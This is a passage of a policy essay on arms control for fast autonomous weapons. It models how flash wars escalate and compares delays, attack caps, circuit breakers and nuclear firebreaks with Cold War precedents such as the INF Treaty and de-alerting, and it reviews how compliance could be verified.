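The difference is enormous, but the delay doesn't change the factor of 1.1. If nobody intervenes, the same 120 responses take 11 minutes instead of one, and the last is just as strong.

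The delay therefore helps only if officers use it to cancel some responses. If they cancel one in ten, the factor falls to 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, and the clash tends to die out. Even that may be hard, because after the first mistaken shot both sides are under real attack, and an officer who sees real missiles coming has a good reason to approve the reply. Officers would need a way to find out how the shooting began, or permission to hold fire without knowing.

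A delay also slows down a clash that would have ended by itself. If each response is 0.9 times as strong as the one before, the fighting falls to 1 percent of its starting level after 44 responses, which take 22 seconds without the delay and about four minutes with it. The total amount of shooting is the same, but another ship might join in during the extra time. For the same reason, a rule should delay attacks but never an order to stop.

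A delay before lethal force would not apply to escalation that happens before anyone fires. United Nations University's *The Politics of Speed* describes a spiral in which software estimates a 70 percent chance that a rival will attack and puts its own side's forces on a defensive footing. The rival's software treats this as a sign of an imminent attack and responds in kind. The article calls for "deliberate friction", including human checks on automated escalation and a limit on how quickly a model can update itself without oversight.

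### If only one side waits

ARI proposes an American law, not a treaty, and concedes that the delay would put the United States at a disadvantage if China or Russia fielded systems that attack at machine speed. In the model, a side that needs 5.5 seconds for each attack could face 11 attacks in that time from a rival that needs half a second.

The waiver would let American commanders avoid this disadvantage. But they would be most likely to use it in a war with China or Russia, where both sides could have fast automated forces. An American law might therefore protect people in smaller wars, where a careful officer could still prevent a mistaken strike, but do little to prevent a flash war.

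A delay on one side alone would produce most of the slowdown if the rival only ever replied to attacks. A pair of responses would take 0.5 + 5.5 = 6 seconds, so 20 responses would fit into a minute and the fighting would grow about 6.7-fold, compared with 2.6-fold if both sides delayed and 93,000-fold if neither did. But the side that waits bears the whole disadvantage, and nothing stops its rival from attacking again before the reply comes.

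The main argument for a mutual rule is that both sides benefit from a slower clash, and if both wait, neither can use the other's delay to make extra attacks. Whether they would follow the rule depends on which of the two games described earlier they are playing.

The rule would not affect both sides equally, though. If one side's software takes half a second and the other's takes a full second, the first is twice as fast. Once both add five seconds, the times are 5.5 and 6 seconds, and the first is only about 9 percent faster. The state that has invested most in speed would therefore give up the most, even though its software would still act first.

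### Limits on number, time and place

A cap on the number of attacks limits the damage even if nobody is watching. In the same model, two swarms of 103 drones each start fighting after a single drone attacks. If each swarm may make only ten attacks before a person has to renew its permission, both reach the cap in under six seconds, and they lose roughly 20 drones between them instead of all 206.

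A cap can also limit the scale of a bombing campaign, which a delay can't do. A cap of 20 attacks an hour would have allowed American forces 480 on the first day of the Iran war, when they hit 1,000 targets. But if a swarm can make only ten attacks before a person renews its permission, an enemy who knows this can send ten cheap decoys and then attack while the swarm isn't allowed to shoot. Defences against incoming missiles would need an exemption, and the person renewing permission would need to know what the first ten attacks had hit.

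The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) wants a treaty that restricts how long autonomous weapons operate, the area they cover, the force they use and the types of target they attack. The treaty would also keep these weapons away from civilians and require that people can supervise them, intervene in time and switch them off. It would ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot predict or explain, and those that target people directly.

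None of these conditions sets a maximum speed, and a weapon that met them all could still fire within milliseconds. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* explains that the limits on duration, area and scale are meant partly to let people exercise judgement about a specific attack. An officer can judge whether one field will be free of civilians for the next half hour, but not whether a whole province will be free of them for a week.

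A shorter time limit makes it less likely that a bus will cross the area while the weapon is searching. As a rough calculation, if buses cross at random, once every two hours on average, the chance that at least one crosses within *t* hours is 1 − e^(−*t*/2). This is about 22 percent for a 30-minute search and about 86 percent for a four-hour search.

The reported attack near Bakhmut shows why the Red Cross wants several limits at once. The drones flew briefly and searched only a set area, so they might have complied with a limit on time and place. The proposed treaty would still have forbidden the attack, both because the drones targeted soldiers and because nobody could call them back.

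### Keeping forces apart and stopping a fight

Keeping forces apart gives people time to decide without relying on anyone's software. If two forces are a distance *D* apart, an attacker moves at speed *v*, and the defence needs *s* seconds to respond, people have about *D*/*v* − *s* seconds to decide. A drone flying at 100 kilometres per hour needs six minutes to cross 10 kilometres. If the defence needs one of those minutes, the commander has five minutes to decide.

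A supersonic missile like the one in the earlier example crosses the same 10 kilometres in about 11 seconds, and a jamming signal crosses it almost instantly. So keeping forces apart works best against slow weapons, including many drones. A distance rule is also awkward where rivals claim the same water, because one of them has to leave to keep 10 kilometres apart. A state could use the rule to push its rival back by arriving first.

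A circuit breaker allows forces to be close but stops a clash once it reaches a certain size. If the two sides responded every half second, a breaker set to stop the fighting once it had grown tenfold would trigger after about 12 seconds. If each response were also delayed by five seconds, the breaker would trigger after more than two minutes, and the commanders might already have called each other.

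No authority could impose a pause on two militaries the way the Chicago exchange imposed one on traders during the flash crash, so the militaries would have to agree in advance on a trigger that both could detect, such as the loss of a ship. If each counted only its own losses, one might stop while the other continued.

A state could also abuse the breaker by causing a small clash to freeze its rival's forces, then attacking with people at the controls. A workable breaker would therefore stop automated attacks but leave missile defences on and let commanders order attacks themselves. An admiral would need to hear from the other side over the hotline before deciding whether to allow automated attacks again.

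### Actions that always need a person

A rule can leave most automated actions alone and require an officer's approval for the few most likely to start or widen a war. These might include the first shot in a place where nobody is fighting, an attack on a crewed ship, return fire against whoever launched a missile, and, for cyber operations, retaliation abroad. Approval has no fixed time limit, so an officer who is unsure can keep asking questions. Jamming could cut off contact with the officer, so the weapon has to be set not to attack unless it receives approval.

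The strictest version would apply to nuclear weapons. Daryl Kimball, director of the US Arms Control Association, thinks keeping a person in the loop for nuclear launches is necessary but not sufficient. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) urges nuclear-armed states to hold technical talks on automated firebreaks, which would block AI-enabled actions that lead to nuclear escalation.

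In an earlier speech, *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, Kimball (2026) proposes that AI used for early warning should have no physical connection to launch authority. A program that mistook sunlight for a missile could then raise an alarm but not launch anything. Kimball also proposes that states not use AI to choose targets for their nuclear war plans, or to choose new ones once a nuclear war has begun.

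A physical gap is a sturdier barrier than code, which someone can change by mistake. But it only stops a machine from launching weapons by itself. A president who sees a false warning and has five minutes to respond could still order a launch, even if the firebreak worked as intended. Kimball also wants states to move away from plans for prompt nuclear retaliation, which would help a president in this position more.

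A firebreak inside one state's nuclear forces would not stop its conventional weapons from attacking a rival's nuclear forces. Altmann and Sauer therefore mention a rule that would forbid autonomous weapons from attacking certain targets, such as nuclear weapons. This rule would be hard to write because a state can't tell its rival where its mobile launchers are without making them easier to destroy, and it might label an ordinary headquarters as nuclear to protect it. The Pentagon's plan to integrate its nuclear and conventional command systems, which Kimball criticises, would make it even harder to tell nuclear targets from conventional ones.

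### Would states accept the cost?

Altmann and Sauer consider an agreement among the leading military powers to limit or rule out encounters between autonomous weapons, especially swarms, and to protect certain targets. They doubt that any state able to field such weapons would sign, because signing would mean losing too much military capability. They also object that the agreement would not address the ethics of letting a machine kill.

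The objection is probably right about swarms. Swarms are valuable because of their speed and numbers, and a navy that has paid for thousands of drones won't want to keep them away from the enemy. The objection is weaker against a short delay that exempts missile defence, because the drones would still be usable. It is also weaker against limits that protect nuclear weapons, unless a state hopes to destroy its rival's launchers in a first strike.

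Altmann and Sauer instead prefer a treaty banning autonomous weapons that take life-and-death decisions away from people. States would lose even more capability under such a ban. Altmann and Sauer argue that it would also bring greater benefits, since it would address the legal, ethical and strategic dangers together. But a government that refuses to limit its swarms because it would lose too much capability is unlikely to give them up completely.

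Horowitz suggests a much less demanding measure, an autonomous incidents agreement modelled on the 1972 US-Soviet agreement on naval encounters. Rivals would notify each other about AI-enabled systems they had deployed and share information about them. The aim is to keep an accident from looking like an attack. This is a particular problem with software because it is hard to prove that a program malfunctioned.

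Advance notice between the two sides might reduce the growth factor, which a delay leaves unchanged, though it would not slow any weapon down. In the earlier example, a less sensitive setting cut the average number of replies to each shot from 1.1 to 0.88. Officers are more likely to choose that setting if the other side has told them it is testing new drones nearby. The message has to arrive before the encounter because nobody can read it in half a second.

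Horowitz expects the agreement to work best in peacetime, and even then neither side could see directly how autonomous the other's systems were. Sharing information could reveal what a weapon can do, or help a rival make its own AI more reliable. He thinks it might be easiest to share safety techniques that don't improve performance, as with the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. But he admits nobody yet knows how this would work for AI. A government could attack on purpose and call it a malfunction, and its rival might have only minutes to decide whether to believe it.

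## Have rivals ever agreed to give themselves more time?

The 1972 naval agreement that Horowitz wants to adapt for AI is one of several that rivals made to avoid a war neither wanted. Most of these agreements gave people better information or removed a reason to hurry, though few made any weapon slower.

One of the oldest such agreements dealt with an automatic weapon, the contact mine, which explodes when a ship touches it, whoever is aboard. At The Hague in 1907, governments agreed that a drifting mine had to become harmless within an hour after the people who laid it lost control of it, and a moored mine as soon as it broke loose. These rules limited how long a weapon could act on old instructions, as the Red Cross now proposes for autonomous weapons, but they gave nobody time to decide about a particular ship. The convention included no inspections and applied only if every country in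 a war had joined it. Russia had not joined, and both Britain and Germany mined the open North Sea during the First World War.

During the Cuban Missile Crisis, a message between the Soviet and American leaders could take half a day to arrive. In June 1963 the two countries agreed to set up a hotline, which saved their leaders hours of waiting without slowing any weapon. In 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, President Lyndon Johnson used it to explain that American aircraft in the Mediterranean were going to help a damaged American ship, not to join the war.

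In the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, the American and Soviet navies promised not to simulate attacks on each other's ships, to stay well clear of them and to give several days' notice of dangerous exercises. The agreement set no minimum distance. Captains could see for themselves whether the other side was complying, and the navies met every year to discuss complaints. Soviet ships still deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea in 1988, but the agreement outlasted the Soviet Union, as did the hotline between Washington and Moscow.

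Both are confidence-building measures, which lower the risk of war by mistake without limiting weapons. They work best when people already have minutes or hours to talk.

### Missiles a few minutes from Moscow

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty eliminated fast weapons by banning American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, according to the National Security Archive's *INF Treaty 1987-2019* (2019).

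The American Pershing II, based in West Germany, particularly worried Moscow. An interview with Mikhail Gorbachev on the Gorbachev Foundation's website (2012) gives its flight time to Moscow as five minutes. His aide Pavel Palazhchenko says it was less than ten in The World's *As landmark nuclear treaty fades, its Cold War authors ask ‘What next?’* (2019). The CIA's *Answer on Pershing II* (1982) estimated that sensors on the Soviet border would first detect the missile 8 to 10 minutes before impact. It gave the range as 1,800 kilometres but noted that the manufacturer had once claimed 2,500, enough to reach Moscow.

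In the earlier model of a nuclear warning, processing and launch take 10 minutes, so a warning of 8 to 10 minutes leaves a leader no time to decide. The CIA said a warning that short was essentially useless to the Soviet Union.

The Soviet response shows why this was dangerous for both sides. Bruce Blair, a specialist in nuclear command, testified in *Russian Nuclear Policy and the Status of Detargeting* (Blair, 1997) that the Soviets tested a system that would have let political leaders launch some missiles directly. Bypassing the General Staff would have saved a few minutes, but it would also have removed people who might have caught a mistake.

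The treaty removed the Pershings but did not give Moscow a full half hour of warning. A decade later, American, British and French submarines still sailed about 3,200 kilometres from the city. Russia had less than 15 minutes to detect an attack, decide how to respond and send the order, according to *Taking Nuclear Weapons off Hair-Trigger Alert* (Blair, Feiveson and von Hippel, 1997).

Each side sent inspectors to check the other's compliance. The treaty lasted until August 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile. American officials also complained that China, which had never joined, was free to build such weapons.

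### Stopping a faster missile before anyone tests it

Submarine missiles could arrive sooner without new hardware. A ballistic missile usually climbs far above the atmosphere because that path uses the least energy. Over a short distance it has fuel to spare, so it can follow a flatter, quicker path. In the American Physical Society's *Physics and Society* (1991), Lisbeth Gronlund and David Wright calculated the difference in flight time for a missile modelled on the American Trident II. The last column below subtracts the ten minutes for processing and launch, assuming that satellites detect the missile immediately.

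| Distance | Path | Highest point | Flight time | Time left to decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,850 km | Normal | 450 km | 12.7 minutes | 2.7 minutes |
| 1,850 km | Low | 110 km | 7.2 minutes | None |
| 3,700 km | Normal | 860 km | 19.0 minutes | 9.0 minutes |
| 3,700 km | Low | 180 km | 12.0 minutes | 2.0 minutes |

(These figures also suggest that five minutes is too short for a Pershing flight to Moscow.)

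Gronlund and Wright (1992), in *Depressed trajectory SLBMs*, proposed a limit on low-trajectory test flights. A military would probably not rely on a flight path it had never tested, and a missile that peaks at 110 kilometres looks very different on radar from one that peaks at 450. Gronlund and Wright also proposed banning faster boosters and manoeuvring warheads, which an attacker would need to reach the most distant bomber bases and to hit hardened targets.

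They did not think low trajectories would make a successful disarming strike possible, because the victim's submarines would survive to retaliate. They worried more that a frightened government would adopt launch on warning, giving its leaders even less time to decide. Earlier attempts to restrict these missiles had failed, and Washington and Moscow never adopted the proposed limit either.

Keeping submarines farther away would also give a rival more time. In the table, moving a submarine from 1,850 to 3,700 kilometres away more than triples the time left to decide. In *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear Use by Increasing Leadership Decision Time*, Steve Andreasen of the Nuclear Threat Initiative suggests a pledge to keep them at a distance, but a rival would struggle to check it because submarines are built to avoid detection.

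### A promise reversible in ten seconds

In September 1991, as the Soviet Union was breaking up, President George H. W. Bush ordered American bombers off alert. For decades, some had been ready to take off within minutes. He also stood down 450 land-based missiles and the missiles on ten submarines, all within days. A week later Gorbachev deactivated more than 500 land-based missiles and six submarines. The two leaders acted without a treaty or an inspection system.

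Christopher Ford, a former US nonproliferation official, calls this a weak precedent in *Playing for Time on the Edge of the Apocalypse* (Ford, 2010). The two countries mostly stood down weapons that they planned to scrap, and they kept powerful missile forces on alert. A leader who received a warning therefore had no more time to decide than before. But the United States kept its bombers, which were still off full-time alert in 2010. A state can apparently give up some readiness in weapons it values, at least when it has other weapons ready.

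In the 1994 *Moscow Declaration*, printed in the Public Papers of the Presidents, Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin promised that by 30 May they would stop aiming long-range nuclear missiles at each other's countries. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the United States removed the target information from three types of missile and aimed the fourth at the ocean.

Russia put its missiles on what it called a "zero flight plan", but Blair testified that their wartime targets remained in memory. The General Staff could use a computer network to re-aim every silo-based missile in ten seconds. The United States could re-aim its own just as quickly.

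Neither side could check whether the other had detargeted its missiles. William Perry, then US defence secretary, admitted in a 1996 letter that "there are no procedures to verify detargeting", according to the *Opening Statement of the Honorable Curt Weldon* (Weldon, 1997). Yet by Weldon's count, Clinton and his officials had publicly claimed more than 100 times that Russia no longer targeted America. Such assurances can make people feel safer than they are, even when the limit itself does little.

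Defenders of the pledge valued it as a sign of better relations. They also argued that a missile launched by accident would no longer hit its wartime target, according to the Arms Control Association's *Yeltsin Offers (Confusing) Detargeting' Pledge* (1997). Blair thought this was true only of American missiles, which would land in the ocean. He believed a Russian missile would automatically switch back to its main wartime target. If he was right, the pledge protected only Russians from an accidental launch by the other side.

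The Pentagon said in 1998 that American forces had stayed detargeted since 1994, according to FAS's *Mutual Detargeting News*. That is weak evidence that such promises last, because keeping this one required almost no sacrifice. The Moscow Times' *Strategic Detargeting a Very Small Comfort* reports that Russian military leaders confirmed detargeting had not reduced their readiness at all.

A minimum delay written into a weapon's software would share two weaknesses with the 1994 pledge. An officer could remove it in seconds, and a rival could not see whether it was still there. But unlike the pledge, which did not slow a deliberate launch, the delay would slow every attack it covered while it was switched on.

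### How long must a delay be?

Adding a short delay to a nuclear launch can leave a leader less time to decide. In the earlier example, a leader with 15 minutes' warning has 5 minutes to decide. If the missiles take 4 minutes longer to prepare, a leader who still wants to launch before the attack lands has only 1 minute. A delay helps when it is so long that the missiles cannot launch in time, because the leader then gains nothing by deciding before the warning proves true or false.

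This is the aim of de-alerting, which means changing nuclear forces so that they take longer to launch. Some methods take much longer to reverse than others. The table draws on Blair's testimony and on his article with Feiveson and von Hippel.

| Step | Time to reverse | Could a rival check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Clearing a missile's target | About 10 seconds | No |
| Disabling truck-mounted launchers | At least a few hours | Yes, in inspections |
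| Leaving a submarine's launch tubes unprepared | About 18 hours | Not without elaborate arrangements |
| Pinning open the ignition switches of missiles in silos | As long as crews need to visit every silo | Yes, in inspections |
| Removing warheads | Weeks | Yes, by satellite and in inspections |

Supporters often cite a false alarm on 25 January 1995. Russian radars detected a rocket rising off the coast of Norway, which began to look like several missiles as its stages separated. The briefcase used to order a nuclear launch was activated, and Yeltsin consulted his advisers. After about eight minutes, officers worked out that the rocket was heading out to sea. Blair and colleagues say this was only a few minutes before the deadline for a response. The rocket was on a scientific mission to study the northern lights. Norway had told Russia about it weeks earlier, but the message had not reached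 the right people.

If Russia's missiles had taken a day to prepare for launch, Yeltsin would have had no deadline. American crews are under similar pressure, with three or four minutes to judge whether a warning is genuine, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (2016).

The political scientist Scott Sagan argues more generally, in Ford's summary, that small faults in a complicated system with no slack can combine in ways nobody planned for, with no time for people to improvise. Extra safety devices may even make the system harder to understand. A long delay adds slack without requiring anyone to predict the fault.

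The 1995 alarm is ambiguous because the officers caught the mistake in time. The same incident can be evidence that the safeguards work or that everyone was lucky, a problem Sagan calls the "catch 22 of close calls."

### The race back to alert

Ford and other sceptics worry that, as a crisis worsened, each government would fear that the other might get its missiles ready first. Preparing its own would look like preparing to attack, so a measure meant to give leaders more time after a warning could force them into a dangerous step days before any warning came.

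Sceptics point to the summer of 1914. Germany's war plan depended on winning quickly in the west before Russia's large army was ready. Once Russia began to mobilise, Germany thought it could not risk waiting.

Suppose two states each need 24 hours to return to alert, and one starts six hours before the other notices. Once ready, it can launch for six hours while its rival cannot. If the rival could return to alert in 12 hours, it would be ready first despite its late start. Ford therefore expects states to compete over how quickly they could restore their forces, or to keep a few missiles secretly on alert.

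He thinks inspections could make matters worse. If each side can see the other preparing, both will start racing sooner, and if neither can, they will distrust each other and have a reason to cheat. Blair, who supports de-alerting, acknowledges part of this problem. Storing warheads away from missiles makes the arrangement easier to verify but also makes verification more important.

The Obama administration sided with the sceptics in its 2010 review of nuclear policy, which Ford quotes. It kept nearly all of America's land-based missiles on alert, partly because if forces were taken off alert, an enemy might attack before the United States had finished returning them to readiness.

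The danger of the race would depend on what the winner could destroy. The 1997 plan would have left 576 American warheads on six submarines at sea. The submarines would have needed at least a day to prepare for launch, but an attacker could not have found them, so winning the race would not have prevented retaliation. Russia was more exposed because it usually had only two missile submarines on patrol. Storing all of a country's warheads in a few depots would be even riskier.

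Ford's own solution is to build command systems that can withstand a nuclear strike, along with missile defences, so that a leader doesn't have to respond to an attack immediately even though the missiles are ready. Stronger command systems seem useful whether or not a state takes its missiles off alert. A rival may respond to missile defences by building more missiles, as in the earlier example of the ship.

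### Would a speed limit start the same race?

A software delay would produce a different kind of race, because either side could lift its delay in seconds. If B noticed that A had removed its delay, B could do the same almost immediately, and neither would be helpless for hours. But B probably wouldn't notice. In the earlier assurance game, B should stay slow only while it is more than two-thirds sure that A is doing the same. A crisis could easily push B's confidence below that level, and both sides might then remove their delays without any evidence that the other had cheated.

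This would be less provocative than loading warheads in view of a satellite, but the limit would still disappear when it was needed most. The objection to de-alerting therefore applies to speed limits too, although they would fail because of suspicion rather than a visible race to rearm.

States could make the limit harder to lift, for example by building it into a part that technicians have to replace on every drone. That would bring back Ford's problem. If one side needed two hours to replace the parts and the other needed ten, the faster side would have fast weapons against slow ones for up to eight hours, or longer if it started first.

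The solution may be similar too. Hidden submarines make a race back to nuclear alert less worthwhile because they would survive an attack by the side that got there first. Similarly, a head start would be worth less against ships whose missile defences had never been slowed, which is another reason to exempt those defences from the speed limit.

Even a limit that both sides would abandon in a crisis could prevent some accidents. Petrov's false alarm and the Norwegian rocket launch both happened in peacetime, when a government would have had little reason to abandon the limit.

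### Which precedents transfer?

*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) compares past attempts to restrict weapons, from the crossbow to cluster bombs. It argues that success depends on how desirable and how feasible a restriction is. Desirability depends on the weapon's military value, weighed against how cruel, indiscriminate or destabilising it seems. Feasibility depends on whether the rule is clear, whether states can follow it and verify that others do, and how many states have to agree.

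The INF Treaty did well on most of these tests. Moscow badly wanted the Pershings gone, only two states had to agree, and inspectors could count missiles. The treaty also restricted what each side owned in peacetime. Scharre and Lamberth find that complicated rules survive better in those conditions than in war. States failed to limit submarine attacks and the bombing of cities because the rules still allowed them to use submarines and bombers in some circumstances, and those exceptions grew in wartime.

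A five-second delay that exempts missile defence and lets commanders waive it looks more like the failed rules on submarines than the INF Treaty. It would also restrict something militaries value highly, which Scharre and Lamberth consider the biggest obstacle. And because AI is spreading to many countries, a bargain between two might not be enough. Even the INF Treaty suffered because China was outside it.

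They also warn against writing technical details into rules for technologies that are still changing. The successful ban on blinding lasers, for example, covers weapons intended to blind people permanently. For fast weapons, a rule that an officer must approve any attack on a crewed ship would probably stay useful longer than one that sets a fixed number of seconds.

Their framework is more useful for comparing proposals than for predicting whether a particular one will succeed. They drew it from the same history it explains, and its categories are broad enough to explain almost any outcome after the fact.

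The 1972 naval agreement is the easiest precedent to copy because it involved two navies in peacetime, required them to give up little, and let each watch the other's ships for compliance. Rules on how close armed drones may come to a rival's fleet would share most of these advantages. The INF Treaty is a better model for weapons such as missiles, whose speed depends on hardware that inspectors can count.

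States might not need a treaty to begin. Bush and Gorbachev took hundreds of missiles off alert through matching announcements, and Scharre and Lamberth find that an agreement's legal status has little effect on whether states keep it. They argue that states usually keep to a limit because they fear a rival will respond in kind if they break it. That fear is much weaker when rivals can't detect cheating, as with the 1994 pledge.

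## How could a state tell whether a rival kept to the limit?

A drone that waits five seconds before attacking looks the same as one that doesn't. Altmann and Sauer point out that choosing between remote control and autonomy may only require ticking a checkbox on a screen. Even if a state let inspectors read its weapons' software, it could change it within minutes of the inspection.

Inspectors for the INF Treaty faced a similar problem because the banned SS-20 missile looked the same from outside as the permitted SS-25. They told the two apart by using a detector to measure the neutrons each missile gave off. AI has no equivalent test, according to Fujimoto and Benz (2026) in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. They are mainly concerned with whether a model will make disastrous decisions, which is harder to measure than a delay. An inspector could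 time a drone's response, but that would show only how the drone behaved during the inspection.

### What an inspection gives away

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Coe and Vaynman argue that inspections have to reveal enough to show whether a state is complying, but not so much that they threaten its security. Sometimes no inspection can do both. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) gives the example of a state that has to reveal where its bases are to prove that a weapon isn't there. The bases then become possible targets in a later war.

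*Dual Use Deception* argues that states need more monitoring when a weapon is hard to distinguish from a civilian product. The same should be true of fast and slow versions of one drone, which are also hard to tell apart. But inspectors who read a drone's code to check for the required delay might also learn which objects it misidentifies as tanks, and their government could then build decoys.

In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a state that cheats gains one point if it is not caught and loses one if its rival finds out and speeds up too, so cheating has no expected benefit once the chance of detection reaches 50 percent. But a state gains only one point from the agreement compared with having none. If inspections that catch half of all cheating would also expose weaknesses that lose the inspected state more than a point, that state is better off refusing the agreement.

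### The glass box

In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, Gubrud and Altmann (2013) proposed checking attacks after they happen instead of inspecting software beforehand, an approach Altmann and Sauer later recommended too. The checks were meant to prove that a person had ordered each attack by a remotely controlled weapon, but states could adapt them to confirm that a required delay had passed before an attack.

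Suppose an operator approves a drone's attack on a truck. The control station records what the operator saw, a video of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and the identities of the operator and the responsible commander. The drone separately records when it fired. The state that owns the drone keeps all these records.

A computer then turns each recording into a hash, a short code that would be different if anyone changed even one bit of the recording. Nobody can reconstruct the recording from the hash. The hash and the time go into a tamper-proof device, which Gubrud and Altmann call a glass box because its hardware and software are open to examination. The station also sends the hash to the drone, where a second glass box stores it as evidence that the station and the drone were in contact.

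An international organisation collects the hash code of each recording during inspections or over a secure link. Once a recording no longer matters to the fighting, the organisation can ask to see it, either at random or because someone suspects cheating. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, expects this wait to last months, but probably not much more than a year. The organisation then computes the hash again, and if it matches the code collected earlier, nobody has altered the recording since that code was made.

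The times recorded in the two boxes show whether the operator's command came before the shot. To check a minimum delay, the boxes would also have to record when the machine made its recommendation. If the machine recommended the attack at 14:03:10 and the drone fired at 14:03:16, the system waited six seconds. The boxes' clocks would have to agree closely. If one gained a second a day, it would be seven seconds fast after a week, enough to hide a missing five-second delay.

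A military could also follow the rule without giving anyone time to think. Its software might log a recommendation to attack every object as soon as it appeared on radar, so that the five seconds ran out before an officer had looked at it. The agreement would therefore have to define carefully what counts as a recommendation. A matching hash shows that a recording has not changed, but the recording could have been false from the start. Altmann says researchers still need to systematically study possible ways of cheating.

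The system checks compliance only after the event because Altmann rejects live monitoring, which could interfere with operations and give the enemy useful information. A flash war could be over in a minute, long before anyone examined the records. Having to produce the records later might still deter a government from removing the delay, but less so if it expected to win the war first.

The records could be more useful after a small clash in peacetime, when a government wants to show that its drone malfunctioned. Altmann suggests that states could start using the records before any treaty exists, with a trusted intermediary holding the codes.

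Much of the technology already exists. Armed forces routinely record their remotely controlled attacks, and hash software is widely used, so Altmann expects the extra cost to be negligible. The complete system is only a proposal, and he wants researchers to test it in simulations before states try it on real weapons.

### Putting the limit into hardware

Hardware safeguards could make it harder to change a weapon back after an inspection. Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, suggest storing the permitted code in read-only memory or building the rule into a special chip. Another option is a device that alerts inspectors whenever the software changes. But a routine update just before a conflict could then look like cheating and make the crisis worse.

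*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a more ambitious design, in which a tamper-resistant processor would accompany each AI chip and certify what the chip had done. States might use it to prove that their drones need a person's approval to attack. A stricter version would prevent the chip from breaking that rule.

If neither side trusted the other's processor, each could supply one, and the device would shut down whenever the two processors' outputs differed. Aarne and Petrie also propose testing a random sample of finished devices. If inspectors test one in 1,000, the chance that they pick at least one of 1,000 compromised devices is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 percent. With 100 compromised devices, the chance falls to about 10 percent, so a state would have a good chance of hiding enough for a swarm the size of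 Perdix.

Companies already make security chips with some of these features, but Aarne and Petrie call the idea of using such processors in weapons "quite speculative". In a war, a military might replace the processor with an unrestricted one. A rival would also need to check that the processor was properly connected to the rest of the drone, without learning too much about the drone.

Many other recent proposals are designed for data centres. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that chips that run only pre-approved work are two to five years away. It also describes restrictions in a chip's built-in software with "rollback protection", which prevents a return to an earlier version. This protection might stop a state from restoring its old software after an inspection. But the controls in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) depend on gathering chips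 in monitored facilities, and drones have to operate outside them.

Fujimoto and Benz suggest monitoring how much computing power militaries use for AI. This would do little to enforce a delay, because waiting five seconds takes almost no computing power.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes registering AI systems, including autonomous weapons, so that each is tied to a legally responsible person. Each system's software would also check its actions against legal rules while it operated. These measures could help a government hold its own officers to a delay, but they would reassure a rival only if the rival could trust the records.

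Rivals could also test weapons together. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) proposes a voluntary consortium that would set common standards for testing AI weapons and could coordinate audits. Each government would still test its own weapons with its own staff. A shared test range would go much further by letting each side time the other's drones.

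### What a rival can see from outside

A state can sometimes detect a violation without an inspection. If the limit requires a five-second delay, a drone that returns fire one second after a shot has broken it. Altmann lists suspiciously fast reactions as a sign of cheating, along with a swarm that splits into more independent groups than its operators could plausibly control. However, a slow response doesn't prove that the rival will keep the delay in place.

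Observers can also attend military exercises, as they do under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military transparency. Gubrud and Altmann argue that a state would struggle to hide the large-scale tests that powerful autonomous weapons need. This argument is good for swarms that find their own targets but weaker for a required delay, because a military could test its swarm openly with the delay switched on and use simulations to predict how the swarm would fight with it off.

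Distance is much easier to check than reaction speed, because radar operators and ships' crews can see how close a rival's drones come. Lamberth and Scharre suggest agreeing on how autonomous ships should behave near other vessels and how armed ones should signal before using force. A navy could then judge the other side's behaviour without seeing its code, though a software update could quickly change it.

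States could also limit a weapon's physical features instead of its software. Lamberth and Scharre give the example of banning all small armed drones, not just the autonomous ones. Inspectors could then look for guns and bomb mounts. But Altmann thinks it is too late to ban every armed uncrewed vehicle, since around 40 countries already have armed drones.

Published doctrine is weaker evidence. *Modernizing Arms Control* (Persi Paoli, Vignard and colleagues, 2020) recommends that governments publish their rules for military AI to build confidence, but warns that voluntary measures like this can be hard to verify. A manual that tells officers to wait five seconds doesn't show that their weapons wait that long. The manual would be more convincing if observers also saw officers practising the wait in exercises.

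### Could a limit hold without verification?

Nearly 40 percent of arms control agreements have no oversight, according to AMC Insights (2026), from Uppsala University. Some of them work. Gubrud and Altmann note that states regularly respect the bans on blinding lasers and on expanding "dumdum" bullets, though neither ban includes a way to check compliance. But these weapons give armies little they can't get in other ways, whereas speed could decide a battle.

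War makes restraint harder. Lamberth and Scharre cite a study of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, which found that when one side broke the laws of war, the other almost always did too. Even an accidental breach can end restraint. Early in the Second World War, Britain and Germany avoided bombing each other's cities, until German bombers strayed off course in August 1940 and hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin in reply, and Hitler then ordered the Blitz. A software fault that made one drone fire too soon could end a limit on reaction speed in the same way.

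The prospects differ by type of limit. This table is a rough assessment that assumes no inspections or shared records.

| Limit | What a rival could notice | In peacetime | In war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between forces | Drones that come too close | Could hold | Ends when the fighting starts |
| Minimum delay | Responses that are clearly too fast | Could hold if cheating gains little | Unlikely to last |
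| Cap on attacks | The number of attacks it suffers | Rarely tested | Hard to keep once a side needs more attacks |
| Human approval for named actions | Responses too fast for a person | Could hold | Weak, especially under jamming |
| Circuit breaker with a hotline | Whether the attacks stop | Rarely tested | Easy to check, but one failure could end it |
| Nuclear firebreak | Almost nothing | Could hold, since each state fears its own machines' mistakes | Could hold for the same reason |
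| Limits on duration and area | How long drones fly, but not what area their officers set | Could hold | Hard to judge from outside |

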